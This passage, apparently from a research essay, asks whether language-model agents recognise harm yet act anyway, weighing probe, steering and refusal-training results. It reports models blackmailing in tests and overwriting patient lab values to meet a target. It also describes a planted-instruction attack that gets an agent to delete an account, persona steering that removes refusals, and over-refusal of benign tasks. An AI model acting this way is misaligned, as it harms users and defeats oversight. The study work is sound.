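| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 → 87 | 13 → 15 | 1.8 → 2.2 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 86 → 89 | 13 → 23 | 2.2 → 2.0 |
| Phi-4 | 94 → 88 | 43 → 19 | 1.7 → 2.1 |

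After training, Qwen2.5 became better at distinguishing harmful tasks from benign ones, while Qwen3 mainly became more cautious. Phi-4 also became better at distinguishing them, even though it refused fewer harmful tasks, because it had been refusing so many benign tasks and now refused fewer of those too. But it became more vulnerable to planted instructions, which succeeded in 39 percent of tests, up from 28 percent before training.

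Results on Qwen2.5 7B allow a rough comparison with the other methods. Text-only refusal training broke the model's tool calling, whereas MOSAIC improved its refusals and raised its accuracy on ordinary multi-turn tool tasks from 21 to 28.5 percent. Steering in *Agent MechSuits* reduced harmful actions more, but those figures cover only single steps at which the agent had been about to do harm. The text-only experiment used just 160 examples, so it doesn't show that text-only training must fail.

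Agarwal and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the safety check and refusal tool without training it. Its recorded refusals of harmful tasks rose from 0 to 92 percent. The zero probably arose because only refusals made through the tool were counted, since Andriushchenko and colleagues had found that GPT-4o refused about half of such tasks. But its harm score, which measures how much of the harmful tasks it completed, also fell, from 0.31 to 0.07. Because its weights hadn't changed, GPT-4o must already have been able to identify many of these tasks as harmful and decline them. This result is better evidence of an unused ability than any of the training results.

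Writing the judgment down may be part of the reason, just as a written BLOCK shifted actions in Chen and colleagues' experiment. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with a general planning step but no separate safety check, it refused 59 percent of harmful tasks, compared with 87 percent with the check. But a separate check isn't always necessary. After training, Qwen3 wrote one in only 0.1 percent of turns, perhaps because its ordinary reasoning served the same purpose.

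### Why direct training can't reveal a dormant connection

Suppose a model refuses 30 percent of harmful tool tasks before direct training and 90 percent afterwards. The training may have strengthened an existing connection between recognizing harm and refusing. Or it may have taught the model to detect harm in tool tasks for the first time, or to refuse when certain tools and phrases appear together. Any of these changes could produce the same refusal rate and carry over to new benchmarks that also use tools.

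Anthropic found that including unused tool definitions in chat training reduced blackmail in agent scenarios, which suggests that a small change in format can sometimes be enough to improve behavior in those settings. But this result concerns the model's own misconduct, so it doesn't show whether such a change would also make the model refuse harmful requests.

A more revealing experiment would find a layer where harm in tool tasks can be read from the activations, freeze that layer and all earlier ones, and train only the later layers to refuse. If the model then refused new harmful tasks and still completed the matching benign ones, the frozen layers' activations must already have contained enough information to tell the two apart. That would rule out a missing representation, but the training could still have created the connection between the representation and refusal. Only an intervention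 on the model before this training, such as patching its harm score, could show that the connection already existed.

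## Whether the gap shows knowledge of values without being moved by them

When a model's activations register harm and the model carries out the request anyway, it may seem to know what is harmful but not care. Writers on AI safety discussed this distinction in 2013, when they debated an imagined AI that granted wishes like a genie. Optimists argued that a genie clever enough to be dangerous would also understand what people meant by their wishes. Others replied that it could understand people's values without acting on them. It might predict exactly how much its owner would hate an outcome and still bring it about, because nothing in its goals depends on what the owner would hate.

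The reply assumed that programmers write the system's goals at the start, when the system is too simple to understand human values. The system later learns to understand them, but its original goals still determine what it does with that knowledge. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a related point about AI systems trained on text. The training data mentions the idea of free people getting what they want, but the writers doubt that an AI acquires a preference for every concept it reads about.

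Language models don't fit the genie story well. Nobody writes down a model's goals, and researchers know of no separate part of the network that stores them. A model that helps arrange a drug handoff is also doing what its user asked, whereas the worry about the genie was that it would do something its owner never wanted. So the transfer gap could at most show that information about harm fails to guide an action, not that the model has a competing goal of its own.

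### What caring could mean in a network

With no list of goals to inspect, the most practical test is causal: does changing the model's internal harm signal change what it does? For a format $f$, such as chat or tool use, we can write

$$M_f = P(\text{decline} \mid do(h = \text{high}), f) - P(\text{decline} \mid do(h = \text{low}), f),$$

where $do$ means that a researcher sets the harm signal $h$ directly. If a model declines 95 percent of requests when the signal is high and 5 percent when it is low, $M_f$ is 0.9. If the same model declines 35 and 5 percent with tools, $M_f$ is 0.3, so harm still influences its actions, but less.

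Caring in this sense comes in degrees and can vary between formats. Zhao and colleagues caused chat models to refuse by steering them along a harm direction, so the claim that language models aren't moved by harm at all is false for those models. Harm could still have little influence on action in some other formats.

Another approach is to attribute caring to the character that the model plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a network learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. To continue a story in which David gives a friend a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself, the network has to represent David's motives, but the Assistant need not share them. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute goals and values to the Assistant, but more questionable to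 attribute them to the network. They are unsure how complete their account is, and leave open whether the network has any agency apart from the Assistant. If the account is right, a readable harm signal might be like an author's knowledge, which affects a character's actions only if the character would act on it.

### From readable harm to not caring

The argument for knowledge without caring goes as follows:

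1. When a model carries out a harmful request, researchers can still read harm from its activations.
2. The model therefore knows that the request is harmful.
3. A model that was moved by harm would have refused.
4. The model didn't refuse, so it knows about the harm without being moved by it.

The tool experiments support the starting point fairly well, the image and conversation experiments less consistently. But a readable internal signal needn't amount to knowledge of harm. It might mark only a sensitive topic, or the model might recognise harmful content without knowing that this action is harmful. Even a model that is moved by harm might fail to refuse, because it gives more weight to being helpful when it can act, or because it learned refusal as a habit specific to chat.

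### A sensitive topic

Probes often respond to things other than harm. Wang and colleagues found that theirs flagged harmless rewrites of harmful requests. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) used separate probes for categories such as employment scams and listed the words with the highest scores. Many were relevant to the category, but the lists also contained "say", "top" and "stopped". Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions can differ between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. We would expect this if models represented fraud and weapons as separate topics, but also if they represented them as separate kinds of harm.

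Results from a multilingual model are some evidence that the signal isn't just a response to particular words. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared harm directions in English and several Indian languages. In a middle layer, where a probe could identify the language only 40 percent of the time, the directions had an average similarity of 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between Indian languages and English. This similarity can't be explained by English trigger words, though it could be explained by a shared topic. The signal was also weak. At best, harmful and harmless requests were 0.95 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75 if the scores are normally distributed.

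Zhao and colleagues' steering experiment is better evidence, because steering the model along the harm direction changed its answer about whether a request could cause harm. A direction that only marked the topic shouldn't do that, unless the model classifies anything on a sensitive topic as harmful. But they ran the experiment only in text chat.

Researchers could test the topic explanation with tools by using pairs of requests that differ in one decisive fact. For example, a patient could ask a clinic's agent for their own file, and a neighbour could ask for the same file. If both requests had the same harm score, even though the model could say which was wrong when asked, the signal would probably be marking medical privacy as a topic.

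### A different balance when the model can act

Suppose a model refuses when $w h > b$, where $h$ is the harm it recognises, $w$ is the weight it gives to harm, and $b$ is the value it gives to completing the task. Its refusal threshold is then $h = b/w$. Tools might raise $b$, because they let the model finish the job instead of just describing it. A higher $b$ would produce the higher refusal threshold that Rodríguez and colleagues found, even if $w$ stayed the same.

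*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with ethical, legal or safety rules. In one, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Another 25 have a lab value just above the limit. MiniMax M2.7 called these values probable data errors and overwrote them all. The 12 models tested committed violations in 0 to 63 percent of runs. When the researchers later asked the models to judge their own violations, the models recognised 61 to 96 percent as unethical. GPT-5.5 recognised 14 of its 17.

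The models made these judgments afterwards, when asked to look for misconduct, and may not have made them while working, so the target may only appear to have outweighed a known wrong. Stronger pressure also had less effect than a simple trade-off between the two would suggest. The paired results imply that the violation rate rose only from 29 to 34 percent when the prompt demanded the target outcome instead of just mentioning it, and it fell in three models.

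The setting sometimes mattered much more. In two scenarios with very similar checks on experimental data, models committed violations in 67 percent of runs when preparing a journal submission and 4.5 percent when preparing a grant renewal. Li and colleagues suggest that perceived consequences and accountability may explain the difference. This is one pair of scenarios with at most 24 runs each, so other details could be responsible. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, so such pressure doesn't always lead to violations.

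Instructions can also affect whether a model acts safely. With safety guidelines in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 acted safely in 69 percent of Tang and colleagues' risky cases, up from 16 percent, though Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 5 to 17 percent. The guidelines may have led the models to give more weight to harm, but they may also have prompted the models to look for it.

The design of *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) could help test this explanation. Its simulated scenarios vary how serious the consequences are, how strongly the environment resists a violation, and who is liable. If models weigh harm against helpfulness, they should refuse more often with tools as the consequences get worse, as they do in chat, but start refusing at a higher level of harm. If refusals changed with who was liable while the harm stayed the same, the models would be responding at least partly to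 accountability.

### Refusal as a habit of chat

Anthropic thinks Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in tests mainly because its safety training data lacked tool use. It also considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded blackmail or other training had generalised badly. In its view, the models fell back on tendencies from pretraining in situations that safety training hadn't covered. Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but still finds concerning behaviour in other simulated deployments. Models may therefore learn good behaviour partly situation by situation, although the researchers were searching for failures, so their findings don't show how common the concerning behaviour is.

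If a model learns refusal as a habit late in training, its knowledge from pretraining should survive largely unchanged, while the mechanism for refusal should be new. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained base models with further-trained versions. In Llama 3.1 8B, a truthfulness direction computed from true and false statements was very similar before and after further training. A truthfulness probe built on the base model was within 4 percentage points of the accuracy of the Instruct model's own probe.

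The refusal direction, which they computed from harmful and harmless requests, carried over much less well. They removed it from the activations for 100 harmful requests and added it for 100 harmless ones. In the next table, "SFT" is Tulu 3 SFT, a separate version of Llama that the Tulu developers fine-tuned on example conversations. The figures are percentages of requests refused:

| Model | Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
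|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | No intervention | 98 | 0 |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1 | 100 |
| Instruct | SFT | 36 | 98 |
| Instruct | Base | 95 | 8 |
| SFT | No intervention | 99 | 1 |
| SFT | SFT | 79 | 100 |
| SFT | Base | 99 | 85 |

The base model's refusal direction has little effect on refusal in the Instruct model, which fits the idea that later training creates much of the refusal mechanism. But Du and colleagues didn't test a separate harm direction, and truthfulness might carry over better than harm does. The base model refused only 21 percent of harmful requests, so its "refusal" direction may mostly reflect the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Adding that direction made the SFT model refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, so further training can connect something already in the base model to refusal, though the Instruct model shows little sign of this connection.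 The scores count only stock phrases such as "I can't", so they measure the wording of refusals rather than whether a model would decline to act.

*Before Retrieval Begins* reports a counterexample to a strict version of the habit explanation. Training on written refusals alone reduced harmful tool calls in three models that still made nearly all the benign calls. To test a weaker version, researchers could train one copy of a base model to refuse in chat and another to refuse in both chat and tool tasks, then compare them on tool tasks and image requests. If the second copy did better only with tools, that would favour a habit tied to each format. If it also did better with images, the training would have taught it something more general about harm.

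### Whether refusal depends on the role

A model's refusals might depend on its role, so that it refuses as a chat assistant but complies as an obedient office agent. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a "compliant persona" direction by comparing activations under instructions to be compliant with activations under opposite instructions. Steering two models along this direction on 313 harmful requests cut refusals from 97 to 2 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69 to 32 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. The persona direction isn't simply the refusal direction reversed, since the cosine similarity between them was only −0.18 and −0.28 in the two models.

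The steering began at layer 20, so it couldn't change anything in earlier layers before the model started its reply. Any harm signal there stayed intact while refusals nearly vanished in Llama. If that signal counts as knowledge, this is a clear case of knowledge losing its influence over behaviour, but the researchers created it artificially. The steering also damaged the output. In Llama, 42 percent of replies bypassed refusal and 56 percent were degenerate, a category that includes incoherent text and partial leaks.

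The persona direction carries much of the steering's effect into later layers. When Zhong and Li removed it at layer 22, the refusal rate rose back to 86 percent in Llama and 76 percent in Qwen, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Their headline result, a return to 97 percent in Llama, is weaker evidence because they removed the direction at layer 20, immediately after adding it at that same layer, which mostly cancels the steering.

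None of this shows that giving a model tools puts it in a compliant role. In the AgentHarm experiment, describing the model as an autonomous agent barely changed refusals until tools were visible. Researchers could test the role explanation by measuring the persona score in each of the experiment's five conditions. If the score rose when tools appeared, and removing the persona direction restored refusals without stopping benign tool calls, the explanation would be much more plausible.

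### Knowing the content but not the action

The clinic agent's lookup call is the same whether the user is the patient's doctor or a nosy neighbour. What makes it wrong is the neighbour's lack of permission, which the request might not reveal. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that this is the usual problem with agents. Harmful text is harmful whoever asks for it, so a model can learn to withhold it. An action's harm depends on the authority it uses, $\text{auth}(a)$, and the authority the user granted, $A$. The action goes too far when

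$$\text{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A,$$

and Li and Zhao say that the model's input doesn't contain $A$. A model might therefore know that deleting accounts can be harmful without knowing that this deletion is unauthorised.

In Li and Zhao's example, a retrieved document asks an agent to demonstrate account deletion on a particular user, supposedly for quality testing. The ordinary model refuses. A version trained to resist planted instructions deletes the account, and it complies with 78 percent of such attacks. Li and Zhao infer that the training taught it to look for suspicious wording, which this request lacks. They add that refusal rates don't show whether a model used a tool limited to one folder or did the same job with access to a whole account. They call an action aligned if it does what the user intended, stays within the granted authority and isn't controlled by an attacker. They want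 software outside the model to check permissions.

This is a serious objection to inferring motivation from behaviour, since an agent can't act on a fact it lacks. Tang and colleagues' results partly support it, because the models they tested were worse at recognising risks in full records of an agent's actions than in short descriptions. But the models did far worse still when they had to act, and the gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it was almost unrelated to their general ability. Difficulty recognising the specific risk therefore seems to explain only part of the failure.

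Li and Zhao's further claim that no training on inputs and outputs can teach a model to act safely seems too strong. In their own example, the ordinary model refused, so its input must have contained enough information for a safe choice. An AgentHarm request to buy a fake passport also states its harmful purpose openly. In Chen and colleagues' workplace scenarios, the prompt included the rule forbidding the action, and the models often preferred the action even after correctly judging it.

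A direct test would keep the request and the tool call the same and vary only the user's permission, stating it in the prompt in some trials and recording it only in outside software in others. If stating the permission made the model carry out authorised requests and decline the others, that would support Li and Zhao's explanation. If the model correctly said that the user lacked permission but called the tool anyway, that would rule out ignorance. Researchers could then make the consequences steadily worse. If the model began to decline, it would be weighing harm against the task. If it kept calling the tool while accurately describing the damage, it would come much closer to knowing values without being moved by them.
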